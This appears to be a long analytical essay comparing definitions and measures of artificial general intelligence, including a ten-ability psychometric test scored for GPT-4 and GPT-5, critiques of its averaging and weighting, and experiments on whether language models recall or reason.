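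### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept Chollet's emphasis on learning but think that generality is the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), they propose aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure progress mainly by how quickly a system learns a new task.

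Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. They also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. They say that when energy and time are limited, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads its effort over everything. They would therefore aim for AI that specialises quickly instead of AI that can already do everything.

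Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides can be right, because they are using "general" for different things. The theorem also supports Goldfeder and colleagues' argument less than they suggest. It averages over all possible problems equally, and most of these have no pattern to learn. Chollet points out that the problems people meet are not distributed this way. One system could therefore be good at nearly everything that matters to people without contradicting the theorem, although specialists might do some of it with fewer resources.

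Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he seeks "general" intelligence while admitting that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This is mostly an objection to the word "general", since Chollet already ties intelligence to a range of tasks and measures how efficiently a system learns them. SAI differs mainly in requiring better results than humans achieve and in including useful tasks that humans can't do. Someone also has to decide which tasks are important, which is much the same problem as with Bostrom's "domains of interest".

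### How well the four systems learn

A web search engine has almost no intelligence by Chollet's definition. Adding pages to its index gives it more answers but doesn't help it learn a new task from three examples. It could find the solution to an ARC puzzle only if somebody had published it, so it can't solve the private puzzles. It doesn't meet the SAI definition for the same reason.

A chess engine also scores very low, even though it can find moves by reasoning that nobody has stored. Its skill came from its programmers' knowledge or from huge numbers of practice games, and it can't learn anything else. Chollet distinguishes the process that acquires a skill from the result, so when an engine learns by practice, its training program has a better claim to intelligence than the finished engine. But a program that needs millions of games to master chess is still an inefficient learner.

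GPT-5 can pick up a simple pattern from a few examples in its prompt, so it is well ahead of both engines. But it would probably do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. Its successors GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.2% and 0.4% in official testing, though the loss of memory between turns may partly explain these low scores. GPT-5 is clearly not AGI by Chollet's standard, nor is it SAI.

The case for GPT-6 Astra is much stronger. While playing, it invented a compact notation for the objects in a game and the order in which to move them. In a maze game with guards, where the testers also let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way, then added others to fight and to predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is hard to explain as recall of stored solutions. Astra seems to learn these games more efficiently than most people when it can keep its reasoning between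 turns, assuming it didn't practise heavily on similar games beforehand.

To be a superintelligence in Chollet's terms, Astra would have to learn that efficiently across the whole range of human tasks. Medical students become competent doctors after seeing perhaps a few thousand patients, and children learn to speak from far less language than any large model is trained on. The games don't show whether Astra could learn a profession it knew nothing about from as little experience as a person needs. This would be hard to test, because its training data covers nearly every profession people have written about.

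## A ten-part test of human abilities applied to GPT-4 and GPT-5

Chollet's puzzles and games test how efficiently a system learns new tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of abilities, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. A system can earn up to 10% for each of ten abilities, and a total of 100% means that it is an AGI. The paper scores GPT-4, released in 2023, at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

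### Where the ten abilities come from

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, explained this. But according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor typically accounts for only 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. More specific abilities, such as Cattell's fluid and crystallised intelligence, may explain some of the rest.

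Psychologists look for such abilities with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. In 1993 John Carroll published a survey of studies that used this method and arranged the results in three levels, with *g* at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Kevin McGrew later combined this hierarchy with the theory of Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the 16 broad abilities in McGrew's version, which also has more than 80 narrow ones.

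Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, left out physical abilities such as smell and touch and grouped most of the others into ten categories. They call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and most major IQ tests now draw on it. McGrew has an obvious reason to favour his own theory. But as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, psychologists had fixed its structure in advance, so nobody can quietly drop an ability because a favourite AI system does badly at it.

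### What the tests ask

The general knowledge part covers things most well-educated people have come across. One question is whether making a sandwich usually takes longer than baking a loaf of bread. Science is worth two points, and a system gets both if it earns the top mark in two of physics, chemistry and biology on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school. Top marks in all three earn nothing extra. A machine that knew more than any person could therefore get at most 10% for knowledge, the same as a well-informed adult.

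On-the-spot reasoning is close to fluid intelligence. In one puzzle, Mark either went to the gym last night or visited his teacher. If he drove, he didn't go to the gym. He would visit his teacher only if they had an appointment, and they had none. So he went to the gym and didn't drive. In another test, the system has to sort cards by a rule it can infer only from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning.

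To test memory storage, a tester introduces the AI to several fictional people, each with a name, age, job and hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the tester opens a new session and asks which of them was the botanist.

Memory retrieval has two parts, fluency and precision. Fluency tests might ask for as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute. Precision tests check whether the system makes things up. For example, a tester asks for the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in his South African campaign. The system should reject the question because Napoleon never fought in South Africa.

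### From 27% to 57%

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | 7 |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | 6 |
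| Speed | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **30** |

Only one of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from general knowledge, and none came from memory retrieval. Seven came from reasoning, the largest gain for any ability. Another ten came from sight and hearing together, where GPT-4 had scored zero.

These gains show that knowledge counts for little in this definition. If GPT-4 had got full marks for general knowledge and changed in no other way, its total would have risen only to 29%. GPT-5 could still know much more than GPT-4 without scoring much higher for knowledge, because GPT-4 already had eight of the ten points and specialist facts earn no marks.

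The jump in reasoning is also less dramatic than it looks, because many of the tests award points only above a threshold. Four of the ten reasoning points are for Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver finds the missing piece of a pattern. A system that does worse than the median person gets none of these points. GPT-4 may therefore have solved some of the problems and still scored zero for reasoning.

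Some critics use an earlier GPT-5 total of 58%, which also appears in AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*. The difference is too small to affect their arguments.

### Why memory counts as a weakness

GPT-4 and GPT-5 store a lot of knowledge but do badly at retrieving it. Both got four of the six points for fluency but none of the four for avoiding hallucinations. To earn those four, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without using a search tool. GPT-5's failure here fits its results on AA-Omniscience, where it gave wrong answers to about half of the questions. The threshold sets no minimum for correct answers, though, so a model could earn all four points by declining to answer almost every question.

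Memory storage is a different problem. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so a conversation leaves no trace in them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and call it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They describe two "capability contortions", in which developers use one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere:

- **Long contexts.** A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers can put a whole project into it, so the model appears to remember the project. But this is expensive, and it doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated experience.
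- **Search tools.** Looking facts up reduces hallucinations, but it hides the model's unreliable recall. It also hides the lack of a memory that grows with experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore switch off search for the tests of hallucination and memory storage, and run the storage tests in a new session. They allow search for questions on current affairs, because old training data can't contain the answers. Google DeepMind, by contrast, plans to test systems with their built-in tools.

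People use notebooks and search engines too, so it isn't obvious that tools should count against a machine. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) suggests testing a system with its tools, then with damaged versions of them, then with none. In an invented example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 70% and then 65%, so its tools mostly extend an ability it already has. Another system's score falls from 80% to 45% and then 20%, so most of its score came from the tools.

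This is a sensible test of how much a system depends on its tools, but a system that always has them may not need to work without them. The better argument for testing memory separately is that looking something up can't replace everything memory does. Someone who kept perfect notes of every French lesson but forgot the lessons could look up any word, but couldn't hold a conversation in French without rereading the notes first.

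### Averages that hide zeros

A system could score a total of 57% by being fairly good at everything, or by being excellent at some things and hopeless at others. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores with it. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that adding up the scores is a mistake, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another.

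Other kinds of average penalise uneven scores. For example, the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of 80 and 20 is 50, but the geometric mean, the square root of 80 × 20, is 40, and the harmonic mean is 32. Two scores of 50 give 50 by all three methods. Fourati uses a general formula that includes all of these:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each as a percentage of full marks, and *p* sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when it is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati's measure averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1.

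| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway (*p* = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

These lower figures are sensitive to how zeros are handled. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks. GPT-5's 16% depends on this choice. If he had used 1% instead, the geometric mean would be about 39% and his own measure about 36%. A zero often means only that a system missed a threshold, so it is hard to justify choosing one replacement value over the other.

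The method is even harsher when Fourati applies it to the parts of a single ability. GPT-5 got seven of the ten points for reasoning, including full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people believe. It got none for the card-sorting test, which is worth one point. Because of this zero, Fourati puts its reasoning at 19% or 5%, depending on whether he weights the parts. Neither figure seems to fairly describe a system that passed most of the tests.

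Fourati also notes that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because the scores depend on how hard the designers of ARC-AGI-2 chose to make it.

He is right about memory storage, though. Mathematical ability can't make up for being unable to retain anything new. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 30% of full marks, the simple total would rise by only three points, which seems too little for the difference between having no lasting memory and having some.

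### Weights and clusters

Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the ten abilities equally. They say they did so because nobody knows which abilities matter most in an AI, and that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds replies that equal weights aren't neutral, since they imply that speed matters as much as reasoning or memory. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything can't build on its experience.

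He proposes weights based on how closely each ability is related to *g* in people and on which abilities depend on others. His example gives reasoning 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. He suggests publishing a range alongside the equally weighted total, for example a total of 58% with a range of 52 to 61%.

With Reynolds's example weights, GPT-5's published scores come to about 64% and GPT-4's to about 30%. GPT-5 scores higher than it does with equal weights, even though it has no memory storage, because Reynolds gives storage a weight of only 7%. This is awkward for his objection that equal weights make too little of missing memory, although he calls his own weights illustrative.

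Changing the list of abilities also changes GPT-5's total, but only by a few points, far less than Fourati's change in the kind of average. McGrew's list of 16 treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would put GPT-5 at about 61%. Google DeepMind's plan leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

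Reynolds also doubts that intelligence is just a list of abilities. He compares it to a biological species, whose members share many features because causes such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those features together. In a person, similar mechanisms help abilities to survive stress or changed conditions, for example by directing attention to what matters most. On this view, a test should also check whether a system's abilities last. Reynolds proposes measuring three things on a scale from 0 to 1:

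- whether the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays the same when conditions change
- how much newly taught material it retains after one, three and seven days
- whether it reduces its errors over several attempts at a task

He combines these with a geometric mean, so a system that scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 would get about 0.54.

Delays don't affect language models as they affect people, however. If its weights haven't changed, a model should solve a new logic puzzle in a fresh session tomorrow about as well as in one today, so its reasoning score shouldn't fall from 70% to 30% overnight, as Reynolds imagines. A delay matters for things that someone has taught the model since training, and Hendrycks and colleagues already test for this. Measuring whether a system can correct its own errors would be a more useful addition.

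### Do human tests suit machines?

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to correlate. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that this may not be true of AI. They treat pattern puzzles as a measure of abstract reasoning, not a strong sign of overall intelligence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that researchers need to test how scores relate to each other in AI systems before treating them as evidence of underlying capacities.

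Krakauer looked for these relations in 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 with results on all five of his main benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than is usual in people. This needn't mean the models have a general intelligence like Spearman's *g*. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so the factor may largely reflect their release dates.

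Comparing models from the same period reduces this problem. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards. By then, developers had begun to train models to reason at length. A second factor seemed to separate depth of search from breadth of recall. If this is right, retrieval and reasoning became more distinct in machines as developers worked on reasoning. However, Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this.

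He also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found that one factor accounted for 66% of the variation across 12 tests. They thought the results showed achievement, similar to crystallised intelligence, and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence. The study predates most reasoning models, so it is poor evidence about current systems.

It is also unclear how real people would score on the ten-part test. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Full marks require multivariable calculus and a score in the top tenth of the population on Raven's matrices, so most graduates would fall short. A system could therefore match a typical well-educated adult with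 a score below 100%.

### Scores for the other systems

A web search engine would score very low under strict marking, because it returns pages and leaves the reader to find the answer. A lenient marker who accepted any page containing the answer might give it most of the ten points for general knowledge. The search engine might also beat GPT-5 at one part of memory storage, since it can index a new page and return it word for word two days later. But it couldn't solve the puzzle about Mark unless somebody had already published the answer. A chess engine would score close to zero, because it can't take part in a conversation and its planning works only for chess.

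GPT-6 Astra has no official score. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website. Astra would probably beat GPT-5 at reasoning, since the card-sorting test resembles the ARC-AGI-3 games, where players must also discover unstated rules. Its AA-Omniscience results suggest that it hallucinates less than GPT-5, but they don't show whether it would get below the 5% threshold on SimpleQA.

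Memory storage is the hardest part to predict. If Astra can't retain anything between sessions without outside help, its total can't exceed 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example, a system that scores 90% overall and zero on storage, to show how a high total can hide a serious disability. Astra might remember the botanist if its software saved notes and supplied them in the next session. The rules for the storage tests ban external tools such as internet search, but it's unclear whether such notes would count as a tool or as part of the system's memory.

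Even a score of 100% wouldn't make Astra a superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and their scale doesn't measure ability beyond that of a very capable person. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so Astra can't score higher there, even if it solves research problems that GPT-5 couldn't.

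## Experiments on whether language models recall or reason

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics in the ten-part test, but it may have recalled some of the answers instead of working them out. To test for recall, researchers take problems that a model can solve, change whatever it could have memorised while keeping the structure, and measure how far its score falls.

A drop in a model's score means different things depending on what the researchers changed. Nwadike and colleagues place a third ability, comprehension, between memorisation and reasoning. A model that has memorised a text can reproduce it almost exactly but often fails if someone rewords the question. A model that comprehends in their sense relies on learned associations, which survive rewording. For example, it can answer that someone who wants to be where the people are might go to "populated areas", because it has learned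 to associate the two ideas. Rewording a question therefore tests for memorised wording, changing the names and numbers tests for memorised answers, and changing the rules tests for habits that work only under the old ones.

The score may also drop because the changed problem is harder or because the model didn't understand the change. If the score doesn't drop, the changed problem may have been in the training data too.

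### Early experiments, 2023 to 2025

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 kinds of task. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary arithmetic but 63 in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. When GPT-4 answered without step-by-step working, it got every two-digit sum right in base 10 but only 23.4% in base 9. It mostly understood base 9, since it could name the next number 90% of the time. It also did much better in base 8 (82.3%) and base 16 (63%), which programmers use, so familiarity mattered more than how close the base was to ten.

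They also swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game, much as Good had suggested shuffling the back row, and asked GPT-4 whether the first four moves were legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

But GPT-4 wasn't only reciting. When it worked step by step, adding 16 worked examples to the prompt raised its base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum, and Wang and colleagues describe reasoning and retrieval the same way.

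Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school maths questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. This suggests that the original questions had contaminated the training data, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

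Mirzadeh and colleagues then added clauses that sounded relevant but weren't. For example, a question about how many apples someone picked might mention that five were small. Scores fell by up to 65%, and they concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. But a model that subtracts the small apples is reasoning badly, not recalling a stored answer, so this result is stronger evidence of fragile reasoning than of retrieval.

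In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents had most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, these documents often contained the answer. For simple maths problems they usually didn't, but many showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or a piece of code. The models seem to have learned a method from the documents and applied it to new numbers, which is more than retrieval but doesn't require inventing a method.

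Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on puzzles above a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the larger puzzles required more moves than the models had room to write out, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

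These objections undermine much of the evidence for a general collapse, but they don't explain why one model could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle and not an 11-move river crossing. The Apple researchers suspected that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the model had seen few examples. This is plausible, and it would mean that familiarity affected the results here as it did in base 9.

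### Chess positions that nobody has played

Researchers usually don't know what a model saw in training, so they can only guess how unfamiliar a problem is. Chess makes this easier to estimate, because databases record which positions people have reached. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three sets of 500 positions:

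- **Well-known positions** had each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- **Nearby positions** came from playing ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start. The researchers discarded any that were in the database.
- **Random positions** had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the board. Most of these could hardly arise in a real game.

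They gave each position to the models as a line of text and asked for the best move. A strong chess engine then measured how much worse the chosen move made the position, in hundredths of a pawn. A perfect move scores 0, a loss above 100 is a blunder, and illegal moves and the worst legal moves all score 1,000.

| Player | Well-known | Nearby | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 35 | 434 | 830 |
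| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | about 51 | about 490 | about 850 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | about 72 | 299 |

(The approximate figures follow from the percentage improvements that Pleiss and colleagues report.)

All the models played much worse and made more illegal moves as the positions became less familiar. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 8.2% and then 51.6%, and Claude's from 2.2% to 17% and then 72%. Pleiss and colleagues consider the increase in illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules of chess are the same in every position, so a player who knows how a bishop moves should know it on any board.

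Claude's figures should be read with caution because the researchers counted misformatted answers as illegal moves. These made up 216 of its 1,500 answers (14.4%) and nearly half of its 456 "illegal" moves. The researchers also asked for each move in a second notation and report that their findings held there too. Gemini made only a handful of formatting errors, so its results are less affected.

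The random positions are also harder in ways that have nothing to do with memory. For example, the player to move may already be in check, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. Even the average loss of Leela Chess Zero, a specialised engine, ranged from 4 to 54 depending on the kind of position. But it never played an illegal move, so the difficulty of the positions can't be the whole explanation. Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on the same positions, and most people would also find it hard to choose a move from a line of text.

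I would expect a model that only recalls moves to gain little from time to think.

Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by about 85% in nearby positions and 65% in random ones. Measured in points, it reduced the loss by about 550 per move in random positions and only 40 in well-known ones. The ratio between the losses in random and well-known positions still grew from about 16 to 25, because the loss in well-known positions fell almost to zero. Pleiss and colleagues stress this increase and suggest that step-by-step reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, which seems wrong given the much larger point reduction in random positions.

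GPT-5 averaged 299 in random positions, with a standard deviation of 428. That is close to the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so most of its moves must have been either very good or disastrous. It often found good moves that it can't have recalled, because the boards were unlike any in a real game, but it couldn't do so reliably.

### Real and invented facts

People use language models to answer questions about a document more often than to play chess, but a model might ignore the document and answer from memory. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, each with 12 questions. The researchers made ten fictitious versions of each article, replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. For example, a passage about the Apollo programme became one about a fictitious space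 programme.

The replacements had to keep the logic intact. Events had to stay in the same order, and if an article said that 14 casualties included nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers also had to add up. An AI system drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half of the question-and-answer pairs.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, but only by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy on both, with 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the fictitious ones. When Tighidet and colleagues counted only reasoning questions whose answers changed with the facts, the drops were larger, at 6.5 to 8.1 points. The 15.7% figure in their abstract comes from one small model on one type of question.

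A small drop in accuracy can still matter to users. Claude's error rate nearly doubled on unfamiliar material, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

Only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about the invented articles repeated the real-world answer. Such matches should have been common if the models were answering from memory. Accuracy also fell on questions whose answer the document stated outright, which need hardly any reasoning. Familiar names and dates therefore seem to make a text easier for a model to process, whether or not the question requires reasoning. Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

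More reasoning didn't remove the effect. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at the lowest of three levels of reasoning effort and 4.4 at the other two. In another test, accuracy was lowest when about half of the names and numbers were replaced with invented ones, and partly recovered when all of them were. A document that mixes true and false statements about the same famous people conflicts more with what the model learned in training than a wholly invented one does.

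### Has the exam leaked?

MemoReason uses newly written questions. Most published scores come from older questions, many of which are on the web with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. It tested six models older than GPT-5, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

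They first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They flagged the 13.8% whose search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The rates for single subjects are very uncertain. For example, the 66.7% for philosophy is six questions out of nine. Finding a question online also doesn't prove that a model trained on it or remembers the answer.

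Next, they reworded 100 questions so that each referred to its subject indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, but the models differed widely:

| Model | Original | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 26.0% |

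The two models with the highest scores lost the most, as one would expect if memorised questions had inflated those scores. But GPT-4o reworded the questions, and if it made a question vaguer or changed its meaning, the other models' mistakes would look like signs of memorisation. A reworded question that describes something instead of naming it also takes an extra step to answer.

In the third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar hid either one of the wrong options or a word in the question, and asked the models to fill it in. They report that this exposed memorisation in 72.5% of cases. That figure is almost certainly too high, because they compare the models with a program that picks words at random, and anyone can guess the missing word in "the ___ of France is Paris". Reconstructing a wrong option word for word is better evidence of memorisation, because there are many possible wrong answers.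 The models did this 14.2% of the time on average, and Qwen3-235B did it 21.4% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1's results are suspicious. It never reproduced a hidden word or option exactly, and its accuracy on the original questions was close to the 25% that guessing would give. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation. More likely, their software misread R1's answers, since R1 writes out long reasoning before answering.

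The audit therefore supports the conclusion that some MMLU questions have leaked and that some models probably owe part of their scores to this. It doesn't show that the models memorised most of the exam.

### Looking inside the models

In all these experiments, researchers infer what a model is doing from its answers. Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of recall and reasoning in the models' internal activity. They scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks, but examined internal activity in only three, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

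For their clearest result on the models' internals, they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question from a model's activity just before it starts to write. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier beat always picking the most common option by 69 points on school science questions, but by only 18 points on logic questions and 11 on maths questions. For the other two models, it was barely better than that strategy on logic and maths. This fits the idea that models can recall a fact at once but have to work out the answer to a maths problem as they write.

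It isn't proof, because the wrong options in maths questions also tend to look more like the right one. Another of Wang and colleagues' measures, the share of internal values close to zero, depended largely on how the question ended. Adding "Answer:" to every question changed the order of the benchmarks on this measure. They therefore claim only that internal activity is associated with the type of task.

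They also replaced the correct option with "none of the above" for six of the models, and accuracy fell by a median of 34.6 points. Adding it as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The models evidently rely on seeing the right answer among the options. They may remember it, but a student who makes a small arithmetic error and picks the nearest option would show the same pattern.

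Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average score on reasoning tasks for 14 of the 16 models. It raised the average score on knowledge tasks for only nine, and the typical change on those tasks was close to zero. Scores also rose more consistently with model size on knowledge tasks than on reasoning tasks. Both results suggest that knowledge and reasoning depend partly on different things, though models of different sizes also differ in other ways.

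### Problems without a published answer

A model can't look up an answer that nobody has published, so new mathematics is some of the best evidence that models can reason, provided the answer is correct and really new.

FrontierMath Tier 4 comes close to meeting these conditions. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, keeps nearly all of the problems private. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of 43 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

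These scores call for caution because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, so outsiders have to trust that it kept them out of training. The test also checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by correctly guessing a pattern it hasn't proved. Neither problem seems enough to explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, but both are reasons to want complete proofs as well.

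The Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, show how easily people can mistake retrieval for discovery. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he wasn't aware of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding published papers he hadn't known about.

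In January 2026, AI systems produced a proof for problem 728 that seems to be new. A program checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The mathematician Terence Tao considered that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. He also noted that earlier work contained similar results proved by similar methods.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it hasn't released. TNW's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many include Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warns the others may contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them, so the unchecked manuscripts are best treated as claims.

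A Lean proof shows that a result follows from its assumptions, as long as the formal statement matches the intended one. It doesn't show whether the result is new, which still has to be checked against the literature, or how original the method is. A model that adapts a known proof to a similar problem is reasoning, but it may not be generalising much.

### How much the four systems rely on recall

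A web search engine relies completely on recall. It may cope with a reworded question, but if someone changes the numbers in a maths problem, it can only return the solution to the old one. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero is at the other extreme. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, and it still plays well from positions that no game would produce.

GPT-5 relies more on recall when it is set to reason less. With minimal reasoning, it plays sensible chess only in well-known positions. With more reasoning, it makes far better moves in positions it can't have seen, but it still often fails when the board looks nothing like a normal game.

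The tasks differ too much to show an exact trend, but the change since 2023 is large. GPT-4 got three-quarters of its base-9 sums wrong when it had to answer immediately, though it could do the same sums perfectly in base 10. In 2026 the best model in MemoReason lost about three points when every familiar name and number was removed. Familiarity still helps every model tested this way, especially when the model has little time to reason or the problem is very different from anything in its training.

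None of these experiments with changed problems included GPT-6 Astra. Its results on FrontierMath are strong evidence that it can derive answers it hasn't stored, at least in mathematics. How much worse it does on unfamiliar material in other fields is unknown, but a paired test like MemoReason could measure this with fairly little effort.

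## OpenAI's definition by work, and claims that general intelligence has arrived

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This mentions neither knowledge nor reasoning, so it doesn't matter how a system gets its answers, which is what researchers test when they change the numbers in maths problems or scatter chess pieces at random. A system that outperformed humans at most paid work purely by looking things up would qualify. Brilliant reasoning wouldn't be enough if the system could only reason about things nobody pays for.

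The charter dates from April 2018, and others have borrowed its definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar one that drops the word "autonomous" and concentrates on measurable performance. For several years, a great deal of money also depended on the meaning of AGI because of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

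### What counts as most work?

The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose an economy consists of 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 programmers who earn $120,000. A machine that outperforms every programmer but no care worker can do 40% of the jobs, but those jobs account for 73% of the pay. It would count as an AGI only if "most" is measured by pay rather than by number of jobs.

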